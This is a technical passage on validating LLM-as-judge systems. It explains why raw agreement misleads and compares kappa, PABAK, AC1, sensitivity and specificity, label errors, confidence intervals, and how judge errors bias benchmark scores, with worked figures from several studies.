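A judge that rarely disagrees with the reference answers behaves almost like one that passes everything, which nobody would deploy. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found this behaviour in models that check the labels of BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Each BLiMP item is a pair of sentences, with a label marking which one is acceptable. Native speakers sometimes don't share the intended contrast. In one pair, the label favours "James is pleasant to flee from" over "James is apt to flee from", but half of the human raters chose the second sentence.

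About 20 people had judged each of 348 sentence pairs. In 19 pairs, at most half of the raters chose the intended sentence, and a validator ought to flag those labels. Tang and Qu point out that a label people reject isn't always wrong, because dialects differ. Three models then picked the more natural sentence in every pair. Tang and Qu compared the models with one person and with a panel of five, scoring all of them against the remaining raters.

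| Validator | Agreement with the majority | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |

A judge that accepted every label unread would score about 94.5% agreement, because people supported the label in 329 of the 348 pairs. All the models score within a percentage point of that. The model with the highest agreement caught the fewest bad labels, and a single person caught the most despite having the lowest agreement in the table.

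The last column is based on only nineteen pairs. On a Quebec French benchmark with 112 unsupported labels, the models did better, catching 38% to 46% compared with one person's 50%, so model validators don't always fail as they did on BLiMP. But the trade-off appears again within BLiMP when the prompt changes. When asked to rate each sentence by itself, the same models caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported labels, but their agreement dropped to between 81% and 90%, so a researcher who chose the prompt with the highest agreement would miss the most unsupported labels.

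Tang and Qu ran ten open models on the pairs, from both languages, whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged in its ratings than on those it had accepted. Deleting these flagged pairs would therefore remove hard but valid questions.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for inflated agreement:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

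Chance agreement is how often two graders would give the same verdict if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. If one passes a share *p* of the answers and the other a share *q*, they would both pass an answer with probability *pq* and both fail it with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Chance agreement is the sum of these two probabilities.

In the Gemini 3 Pro table, the people passed 57.4% of the plans and the judge passed 61.8%. Chance agreement is 0.574 × 0.618 + 0.426 × 0.382 ≈ 0.517, and kappa is (0.922 − 0.517) ÷ (1 − 0.517) ≈ 0.84. For the judge that passes everything when 95% of answers are correct, chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Its actual agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

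Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs are arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. A cut-off can still decide whether a judge counts as validated. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of model-written situation reports for humanitarian work, set a threshold of 0.7. All four of its judges reached the threshold on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

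Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. If Gemini 3 Pro had made 12 false passes and 44 false fails, with the same numbers of correct passes and correct fails, its kappa would still be 0.84, because the formula treats the two graders alike. That makes sense when the graders are two people of equal standing, but less when one is a judge being tested against the other. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose model judges, argues on these grounds that chance correction is irrelevant when the labels are the truth.

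### When kappa is low although errors are few

Kappa has the opposite problem when nearly all answers fall into one class. If Gemini 3 Pro's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the base rate of correct answers rises from 57% to 99%, agreement rises from 92.2% to 97.0%, while kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.35. Kappa falls because chance agreement is already 0.95 when 99% of answers are correct, so a 3% error rate takes up most of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

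When only one of two annotators gives every item the same label, kappa is 0 however often they agree. This happened with human annotators in some subsets of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many blame it on how the formula estimates chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the objection. Two raters may both say "correct" most of the time because they can see that most answers are correct, yet kappa treats much of their agreement as guessing.

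Two alternatives to kappa are common. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at one half for two labels, so the formula reduces to 2 × agreement − 1. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets chance agreement to 2*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average of the two graders' pass rates. This term is at most one half and shrinks towards zero as the labels become more lopsided, whereas kappa's chance term grows.

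In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two annotators judge whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. Some answers had source labels or displayed evidence. The annotators agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both said "equivalent" for 183 of the 200. Zhao and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92. They leave out kappa because it is known to drop sharply when nearly all pairs get the same label. Kappa calculated from their counts would be around 0.1.

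That low value reflects how little the annotators agreed on labels other than "equivalent", and is not just a quirk of the formula. They agreed on 184 pairs, but only one of those had such a label, and they disagreed on 16. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends calculating agreement separately for each category when one is rare. The calculation divides twice the number of joint labels by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. This gives 366 ÷ 382, or 96%, for "equivalent" and 2 ÷ 18, or 11%, for everything else. The data are good evidence that most of the pairs are equivalent, which is what Zhao and colleagues needed, but they are no evidence that the annotators can reliably identify a pair that isn't.

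In judge validation, the rare category usually matters most because the judge is meant to catch wrong answers. The next table shows all the coefficients for a judge with Gemini 3 Pro's sensitivity and specificity, and for one that passes every answer.

| Judge | Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro's error rates | 57% | 92.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
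| Gemini 3 Pro's error rates | 95% | 96.5% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Passes everything | 95% | 95.0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's error rates | 99% | 97.0% | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Passes everything | 99% | 99.0% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

PABAK and AC1 don't solve the problem that led people to use kappa. Both stay high for the competent judge, but they stay just as high for the useless one, and at a base rate of 99% the useless judge ranks first. This is unavoidable with PABAK, which is only agreement on a different scale. AC1 behaves much the same way when labels are skewed. In one of the worked scenarios in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, all the agreement is in a single cell and kappa is negative, yet AC1 is very close to the raw agreement.

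AC1 can also earn a more favorable label than kappa for the same decisions. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared a rater with a senior colleague over 1,170 decisions and found 91.2% agreement, a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885. On the Landis and Koch scale, that kappa is "substantial" agreement and that AC1 is "almost perfect". The scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

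Sensitivity and specificity avoid most of this because each is calculated from only one class of answers. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends averaging the two. A judge that passes everything gets an average of 50% at any base rate, while Gemini 3 Pro gets 91.4% and GPT-5 gets 88.9%. The average is a reasonable choice for ranking many judges at once, although it again hides which of the two errors a judge makes. If only ten of the sampled answers are wrong, any estimate of specificity is very rough, and averaging doesn't fix that.

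### Twenty-one judges and a chance level of 0.69

The largest comparison of percentage agreement with kappa is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. The judges chose the better of two answers rather than checking one answer against a reference, but the statistics are the same.

| Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
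|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates judges' ability, by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, and that kappa should be the headline figure. They explain the large gap by saying that MT-Bench's labels are evenly divided between "A", "B" and "tie", with a chance level of about one third, and that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

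Balanced labels don't explain the kappa of 0.51 that the paper reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they keep chance agreement low. If people use three labels equally often, a judge that ignores the answers will match their labels a third of the time, however often it chooses each label. With that level of chance agreement, the model's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance level that the published figures imply:

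chance agreement = (agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.849 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.69, and for the other judges it is between 0.66 and 0.72. A chance level of 0.69 would require about 80% of the labels to be the same, but the labels are described as balanced.

A likelier reason is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called a tie when they define agreement, but their definition of kappa doesn't exclude them. Suppose that a fifth of the human labels are ties and the rest are split evenly between A and B. A judge that never says "tie", picks A and B equally often, and matches the human label on 85% of the other comparisons has 85% agreement without ties. With ties included, agreement is 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. The paper reports a similar kappa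 for judges with 85% agreement, and most of the apparent gap between the two figures comes from the ties.

The RewardBench figures do fit the formula. The researchers shuffled the answers so that the better one was equally likely to be A or B, which should make chance agreement about 0.5. The published figures imply 0.50 to 0.60. When chance agreement is exactly 0.5, the gap between agreement and kappa equals the share of disagreements, so a judge with 94% agreement has a kappa of 0.88. The gap is small on RewardBench because the judges make few errors. The shuffling was necessary because the benchmark's standard loader always puts the better answer first. Without shuffling, "A" would have been the only correct label, and every judge would have had a kappa of 0.

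So the 39-point gap is a poor measure of how much an agreement percentage exaggerates. Other results from the study are more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1% of the MT-Bench comparisons, only a point below the best judge. But on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its agreement was 66.4% and it ranked 20th of 21 by kappa. A judge's validation figure on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

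A judge's agreement with itself is even less informative about its accuracy. When Norman and colleagues repeated the JudgeBench runs, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts (a reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), but its kappa with the correct labels was 0.29, because it was repeating the same mistakes.

### What a validation report must contain

The most useful figures a report can print are the four counts: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Every statistic in this section can be calculated from them, and readers who care more about one kind of error can weight it accordingly. An agreement figure alone doesn't show how the errors are split between the two kinds. If 950 of 1,000 sampled answers are correct and the judge's agreement is 92%, the judge made 80 errors. These could include all 50 wrong answers or none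 of them, so the judge's specificity could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A report with no room for a table can give the same information by stating sensitivity, specificity and the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the sample. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the treatment of a throat cancer, reports these figures for four judges, with 456 positive and 557 negative labels from physicians. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends reporting separate rates of false accepts and false rejects, each with an interval for sampling error. Kappa is worth adding when the report also gives the kappa between two people on the same answers, but PABAK adds no information beyond the agreement percentage.

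Researchers also have to report how they chose the sample. Picking equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is a sensible way to measure specificity, but the sample's agreement and precision then won't match those on the full benchmark. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes the sampling method in its checklist, along with the judge's exact version, prompt and configuration. For a judge that compares answers with references, the configuration should include whether the judge saw the reference during validation, because removing the reference changed Gemini 3 Pro's results.

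Finally, a report should break down the counts by the kinds of answer the judge will grade. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one judge had a kappa of 0.76 on items from reports written by professionals and 0.47 on items from machine-written reports, which were the kind it was meant to assess. One sentence can give the basic result for Gemini 3 Pro on the 720 plans: given a reference plan, the judge passed 401 of 413 correct plans and 44 of 307 wrong ones.

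## Whom the judge is compared with, and on how many cases

The four counts depend on labels, and labels can be wrong too. A label may come from a person, a string comparison, another model or a plan validator. For pass-or-fail verdicts, agreement depends on three error rates:

agreement = 1 − *j* − *l* + 2*b*

Here *j* is the share of answers the judge gets wrong, *l* is the share with a wrong label, and *b* is the share where both are wrong. The last term is needed because the judge and the label agree when both are wrong about the same answer. If the judge and the labels are each wrong on 5% of the answers, agreement is 90% when none of their errors overlap and 100% when all of them do. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a judge is accurate only if the labels come from a source that doesn't share its mistakes.

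### People who read the same reference

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and 5% of its reference answers are false. If the judge and the human graders both follow the references exactly, they agree on all 1,000 verdicts, but 50 of those verdicts are wrong. With free-text answers, fewer verdicts may be wrong, because an answer that differs from both the truth and the false reference is correctly failed. The perfect agreement shows that the judge and the graders read the references alike, but it is no evidence that the references are true. Krumdick and colleagues found 15 bad references among 40 in MT-Bench.

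Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Plan-Bench* that their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached the same verdict as human graders on all 200 responses checked. The benchmark has 699 questions about images, 230 of them about planning, for instance which moves turn one arrangement of objects into another. Many questions have several right answers, so the researchers wrote hints that list acceptable alternatives, such as two steps that can be done in either order. The judge receives the reference answer, any hint and the candidate answer, but not the question or the images. The human graders used the same references and hints.

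This is strong evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Flash applies a reference and a hint much as a person would. But if a hint leaves out a valid plan, the judge and the human grader both fail a response with that plan, and agreement stays at 100%.

Scores on the rearrangement questions suggest that this is worth checking. Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got only 10% of them right, while Qwen3.8-27B got 66%. Yet Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 93% on planning questions about limited capacity. These two models may be bad at rearranging objects, or they may write their plans in a form that the hints don't cover. The 200-case check can't show which explanation is right, because the graders relied on the hints.

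An earlier stage of the work gives better evidence that the reference answers are correct. Three reviewers checked every candidate question, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. They rejected 364 of 2,580 candidates because the annotation or reference answer was wrong. Some errors may have got past the reviewers, and the agreement figure doesn't measure how many.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, made a similar check with a less perfect result. Their benchmark tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions, and Qwen3-32B judges the answers. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, with the question and the reference in view, and a third settled disagreements when needed. The researchers print all four counts:

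| | Label: correct | Label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B passes | 190 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B fails | 15 | 88 |

The judge agrees with the labellers on 278 of 300 cases (92.7%), and is about equally good at recognising correct answers (92.7%) and wrong ones (92.6%). The labellers did not have the long records, so they could notice when the judge misread a reference answer but were unlikely to notice when the reference answer itself was wrong.

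### People who work without it

A grader who doesn't see the reference has to work out whether the answer is right. This takes longer, but an incorrect reference can't mislead them.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding the deals on offer at an amusement park. The judge, GPT-5-nano, reads the task, the list of actions and the final page, and decides whether the agent did what the task required. Neither the judge nor the researchers had a reference answer to compare with. The researchers labelled 50 of these cases themselves and agreed with the judge on 43. The same model also checks whether an agent has completed each intermediate step, and the researchers agreed with it on 41 of 50 of those cases.

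GPT-5-nano's agreement figures of 86% and 82% are lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100% on Plan-Bench, but GPT-5-nano had a harder job. It had to work out whether the task was done, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash only had to compare texts. The 86% agreement is therefore more direct evidence about correctness than the 100%.

People who work without a reference still make mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, they make the judge look worse than it is. When 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 95% of them, and a judge that is wrong on 5% of the answers agrees with 90.5%. People can also make the same mistakes as the judge. If a click has no effect on a website but the agent's log records it as successful, a person and a model that both rely on the log will reach the same wrong conclusion.

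A benchmark with references can use both kinds of grader. Graders who see the reference measure how often the judge misreads it. Other graders answer a sample of the questions without seeing the reference, and a third person investigates every mismatch to estimate how many references are false. If the judge misreads 2% of the references and 5% of the references are false, at most 7% of the verdicts are wrong. Checking references is slow, but researchers need to do it only once, and the result holds for every model and judge later used with the benchmark.

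### String matching and plan validators

String matching takes so little compute that it can label every answer. In *DIFFUPLAN*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) ran twelve systems on 1,625 questions that need several searches, such as who wrote the novel behind a 1931 vampire film, and had Qwen3.5-9B grade all 19,500 answers. The judge's verdicts matched exact string comparison on 86.5% of the answers, and matched a looser rule, which passes any answer that contains a reference answer, on 92.7%.

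Neither number measures the judge's accuracy, because both string rules make errors, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. One of the twelve systems, DLLM-Searcher, puts its answers inside long sentences. The published scores imply that exact comparison passed only one of its 1,625 answers, while the judge passed 571. This system therefore accounts for more than a fifth of all disagreements with exact comparison, and the judge is probably right in most of them. The looser rule is too lenient, because it passes a response that lists several candidates if one of them is correct, while the judge is instructed to fail such a response.

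Separating the disagreements by direction is more useful. If the reference is correct, a judge that fails an exactly matching answer has almost certainly made an error. When the judge passes an answer that exact comparison rejects, it may also have made an error, or it may have recognized a correct answer in a different form, which is the reason to use a judge. Researchers can count the exact matches that the judge failed across the whole benchmark with little effort, and have people check a sample of the answers it passed that don't match.

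For plans, a validator is a much better standard because it doesn't use the reference plan. It accepts any plan that works, so comparing a judge with it reveals a false fail when the judge rejects a valid alternative. It also checks every step, so it would catch a small slip that a judge and a hurried person might both miss, such as forgetting to put B down in the three-block world.

Agreement with a validator shows that the judge is right about the plan under the rules in the domain file, but not that those rules are correct. A validator also needs someone to have written the rules down, and nobody has done this for most websites.

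### Other models

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues also had four other models grade the 300 answers with the same prompt. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8%, with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%, with Claude 4.6 on 88.8% and with DeepSeek-v3.2 on 84.7%. These results made the researchers more confident that the choice of judge doesn't much affect how the tested methods rank.

The 92.8% agreement between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 is consistent with an error rate for GPT-5.4 anywhere from 0% to about 15%. Measured against the human labels, Qwen3-32B was wrong on 22 answers, and it disagreed with GPT-5.4 on about 22. (92.8% of 300 isn't a whole number, so a few verdicts were probably missing.) If the two sets are the same answers, GPT-5.4 was right every time. If they don't overlap, GPT-5.4 made all 22 of Qwen3-32B's errors and about 22 more.

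Shared errors cause this wide range. Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of the answers agree on 82% of them if their errors are unrelated. If 60% of each judge's errors fall on answers the other also gets wrong, they agree on 92%, even though each is still wrong on 10%.

LLM judges are likely to make some of the same errors, because they learn from much the same text and an answer that is fluent and almost right is likely to fool several of them. In a validation study they usually also get the same prompt and the same reference, so a vague instruction or a false reference can lead them all to the same wrong verdict.

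Low agreement between models is more informative. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-32B disagreed on 46 answers. Since Qwen3-32B was wrong on only 22, DeepSeek-v3.2 must have been wrong on at least 24, and possibly on as many as 68. Even without human labels, 46 disagreements would mean that at least one judge was wrong on at least 23 answers. Adding a second judge is therefore an easy way to detect errors and to find answers that a person should read.

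### How well people agree with each other

Whether 92% agreement is good depends on how often two qualified human graders agree with each other on the same answers. If they agree on 85%, a judge at 92% is doing very well, but if they agree on 99%, the judge is making mistakes that people don't make. At least two people labelled every answer in AMA-Bench, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed, so it is hard to say how close Qwen3-32B comes to a human grader.

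*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Researchers who compared judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but reliability varied a lot between tasks. The researchers also used different measures, including agreement rates, several versions of kappa and correlations.

When experts disagree with each other, researchers have to decide what counts as agreeing with them, and their choice can greatly change the result. If three doctors are unanimous on 60% of the answers, a judge that tosses a coin agrees with the majority half the time. But it agrees with *at least one* doctor 70% of the time, because either verdict matches at least one doctor on the 40% of answers where they disagree. With five doctors who are unanimous on 40% of the answers, that figure rises to 80%. A figure for agreement with at least one expert means little unless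 the report also shows how often each expert agrees with at least one of the others.

Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining annotators. If doctor A agrees with doctors B and C on 84% of the answers on average, and the judge agrees with them on 86%, the judge could take A's place. The test then repeats the comparison for B and C. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test allows the judge to fall slightly short, by a margin that researchers choose according to the type of annotator. Across ten datasets and six models, Calderon and colleagues found that models could sometimes replace people.

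One practical objection is that the test requires the same people to label every item, and crowd workers often stop after a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon, raise this objection in *AltRA-Test* (2026), where they found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the existing tests.

Their replacement needs at least three human labels per item, from any annotators. For each item it draws three labels at random and swaps one for the model's. It then compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human panels, and repeats this over many random resamples of the items. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if the human panels score 0.80 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, the mixed panels must stay above 0.78 in at least about 95% of the resamples.

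Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompting technique, though picking the best of several prompts gives a model several chances to pass. The result depended mostly on the task. Omar and colleagues also warn that the test is meaningful only where people agree with each other to some extent, and recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2 on the same scale.

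Both tests have a more serious problem when the graders work from a reference. If three people follow the same false reference, they agree with each other, and a judge that also follows it passes easily. Omar and colleagues designed their test for tasks where human judgment defines the correct label, such as rating the quality of a response, but whether a plan reaches its goal doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. For plans, the tests can show that a model grades as consistently as a person, but not that either grades correctly.

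### How many cases

Even with perfect labels, agreement on a sample only estimates agreement on all the answers. The simplest 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the agreement and *n* the number of cases. For 43 matches out of 50 it runs from 76% to 96%. For 200 out of 200 it gives exactly 100% with no margin at all, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better with small samples and high percentages:

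(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 43 out of 50 this is (0.898 ± 0.104) ÷ 1.077, or about 74% to 93%.

If a judge's true rate of agreement with people is *r*, its chance of matching them on all 200 answers is *r*²⁰⁰. A judge that disagrees with people on one answer in a hundred has a 13% chance of a perfect score. The chance drops to 2.5% when *r* is about 98.2%, which is the lower end of the exact 95% interval. Feng and colleagues tested 28 models on 699 questions, for a total of 19,572 verdicts. An agreement rate of 98.2% would mean about 350 disagreements.

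The table applies the exact calculation to the perfect scores and the Wilson formula to the others.

| Check | Graders saw a reference | Matches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, all responses | Yes | 200 of 200 | 98.2–100% |
| Feng and colleagues, planning only | Yes | 66 of 66 | 94.6–100% |
| Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, all answers | Yes | 278 of 300 | 89–95% |
| Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, wrong answers only | Yes | 88 of 95 | 86–96% |
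| Aghzal and colleagues, whole tasks | No | 43 of 50 | 74–93% |
| Aghzal and colleagues, single steps | No | 41 of 50 | 69–90% |

Fifty cases are too few to distinguish a judge that is right on 74% of web tasks, which would be nearly useless for comparing similar agents, from one that is right on 93%, which would be quite good. Estimating an agreement of about 92% to within 3 points either way takes about 314 cases, and to within 1 point about 2,830.

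Estimating specificity takes even more cases, because only the wrong answers count towards it. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them. A judge that catches all ten could still have a true specificity of only 69%.

None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels. If 5% of the references are wrong, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of agreement with a set of references that includes those errors.

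#### Several answers to one question

The formulas assume that cases are independent. Answers to the same question usually aren't, because a badly worded reference can cause the judge to misjudge all of them. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same question. For example, if *ρ* is 0.5, ten answers to each of 20 questions are equivalent to 200 ÷ 5.5, or about 36, independent cases. Perfect agreement on 36 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of 90%.

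Zhou and colleagues have twelve answers to each question, so with the same correlation their 19,500 answers carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones, which is still plenty. But their figures cover only twelve systems, and one with an unusual style lowered the agreement with exact comparison by about 2 points.

#### Easy cases

Even a large, independent sample can be too easy. In Plan-Bench, 183 questions have a single letter as their answer, which any judge should be able to check. These make up 86% of the questions without hints, so most of the 67 sampled responses without hints probably had single-letter answers. The 133 responses with hints are a better test. A perfect score on those alone has a lower limit of 97.3%, which is still very good.

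The sample probably also had a good mix of right and wrong answers. The responses came from three models that score 75%, 44% and 36% on the benchmark. If each model supplied a third of the responses, about half were wrong, which gave the judge plenty of chances to pass a wrong answer.

In AMA-Bench, all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested. The judge also grades memory systems that get as little as 12% right, and their wrong answers may look quite different from GPT-5.2's.

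Suppose 80% of a benchmark's answers are easy to grade and 20% are hard, and the judge is right on 99% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.2%, but a sample of only easy answers would suggest 99%. A random sample of 200 would give about the right overall figure, but it would contain only about 40 hard answers. If the judge were right on 28 of those 40, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on hard answers would run from 55% to 82%.

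It is better to sample the two groups separately, with perhaps 100 answers from each, and then weight the results by the groups' real shares. Without the weights, this sample would show 84.5% agreement, which is too low. Answers on which two judges disagree make a convenient hard group. The people who label them should also label a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, since any errors the judges share are among the answers they agree on.

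## How judge errors change benchmark scores

Judges with the same agreement rate can give a model different scores, depending on how their errors split between false passes and false fails. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three judges each agree with the labels on 92% of its answers, so each makes 80 errors. If all 80 are false passes, the judge passes 580 answers and the model scores 58%. If all 80 are false fails, the judge passes 420 and the model scores 42%. If there are 40 of each, the errors cancel and the model gets the correct score of 50%.

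The error in the score depends only on how unbalanced the two kinds of mistake are:

observed score − true score = (false passes − false fails) ÷ number of answers

A judge that agrees with the labels on 92% of a set of answers can therefore change the score on that set by at most 8 points, and usually changes it by less. Gemini 3 Pro, with 92.2% agreement on the 720 labelled plans, made 44 false passes and 12 false fails, which raised the overall score by 4.4 points. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how a scam will unfold, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a model's answer covered each of 199 reference actions. A human reviewer agreed with it on 92.0% of them, but the published precision and recall imply 10 false passes and 6 false fails, so its errors raised the score by only 2 points.

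Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues measured this effect early, in *Judging the Judges* (2024). They had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and thirteen LLM judges compare the answers with references. People found the answers easy to grade, and individual graders matched the majority on 98.5% of them. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the best judges of the time, had chance-corrected agreement with the human graders in the high 80s out of 100, which many researchers would call excellent. The scores they gave the models still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points.

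Thakur and colleagues also write that judges with over 90% agreement could give scores that are more than 10 points off. This is impossible on a single set of answers, because disagreements on fewer than 10% of the answers change the score by less than 10 points. The two figures probably cover different sets of answers.

### The score formula

A judge passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong answers at a rate of one minus its specificity. If a model's true score is *p*, then on average:

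observed score = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Gemini 3 Pro's sensitivity on the labelled plans was 0.971 and its specificity was 0.857, so the formula becomes 0.143 + 0.828*p*. A model that got every plan wrong would score 14.3%, and a perfect planner would score 97.1%. A 10-point improvement in true accuracy raises the observed score by only 8.3 points. The factor 0.828 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

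The observed and true scores are equal at one point only:

*p* = (1 − specificity) ÷ ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For Gemini 3 Pro, the judge's errors cancel out when a model's true score is 83%. Models with a lower true score are rated too high because they produce many wrong plans, some of which the judge passes by mistake. Models with a higher true score are rated too low.

We can apply the same formula to Thakur and colleagues' judges. They describe each judge by the chance that it decides correctly and the chance that it otherwise marks the answer "correct". The first number is Youden's *J*. For Llama 3.1 70B, the judge in ActionReasoningBench, the numbers are 0.88 and 0.82, which give a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 90%. Llama 2 70B has 0.66 and 0.99, which give a sensitivity of almost 100% but a specificity of only 66%. A model with a true score of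 40% would get about 45% from Llama 3.1 and 60% from Llama 2. A model with a true score of 80% would get 80% and 86%, so Llama 2 would shrink the 40-point gap between the two models to 26 points.

### Twelve models on the Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun and colleagues labelled 60 plans from each of twelve models, and they report the human and judge scores for each model. The table's last column gives the formula's prediction from the human score, using unrounded error rates.

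| Model | Human score | Judge's score | Difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 85.0% | −1.7 | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3% | 81.7% | +3.3 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 81.7% | +5.0 | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 76.7% | +6.7 | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 68.3% | +5.0 | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 51.7% | 56.7% | +5.0 | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0.0 | 57.1% |
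| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.0% | 51.7% | +1.7 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.3% | 55.0% | +6.7 | 54.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 43.3% | 48.3% | +5.0 | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.3% | 40.0% | +1.7 | 46.1% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 31.7% | 40.0% | +8.3 | 40.5% |

The formula closely predicts the judge's scores for both the weakest model (40.5% predicted, 40.0% actual) and the strongest, GPT-5 (86.1% predicted, 85.0% actual). These two models are 55 points apart when people grade them and 45 points apart when the judge does. GPT-5 is the only model above the 83% crossing point and the only one the judge scored lower than people did.

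This comparison illustrates the formula but isn't an independent test of it. The sensitivity and specificity come from the same 720 plans, so the predictions have to be about right on average. The comparison can only test whether one pair of error rates fits all twelve models. The data are compatible with that, since the predictions miss by an average of 2.7 points, about what chance would produce with 60 plans per model.

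The Qwen models may be an exception. Across all three, the formula predicts that the judge will pass about 11 more plans than people did, but the judge passed only 2 more. That difference of about 2.5 standard deviations would be fairly convincing if anyone had suspected Qwen beforehand, but among twelve models from five companies, some group is likely to look odd by chance.

### When rankings survive

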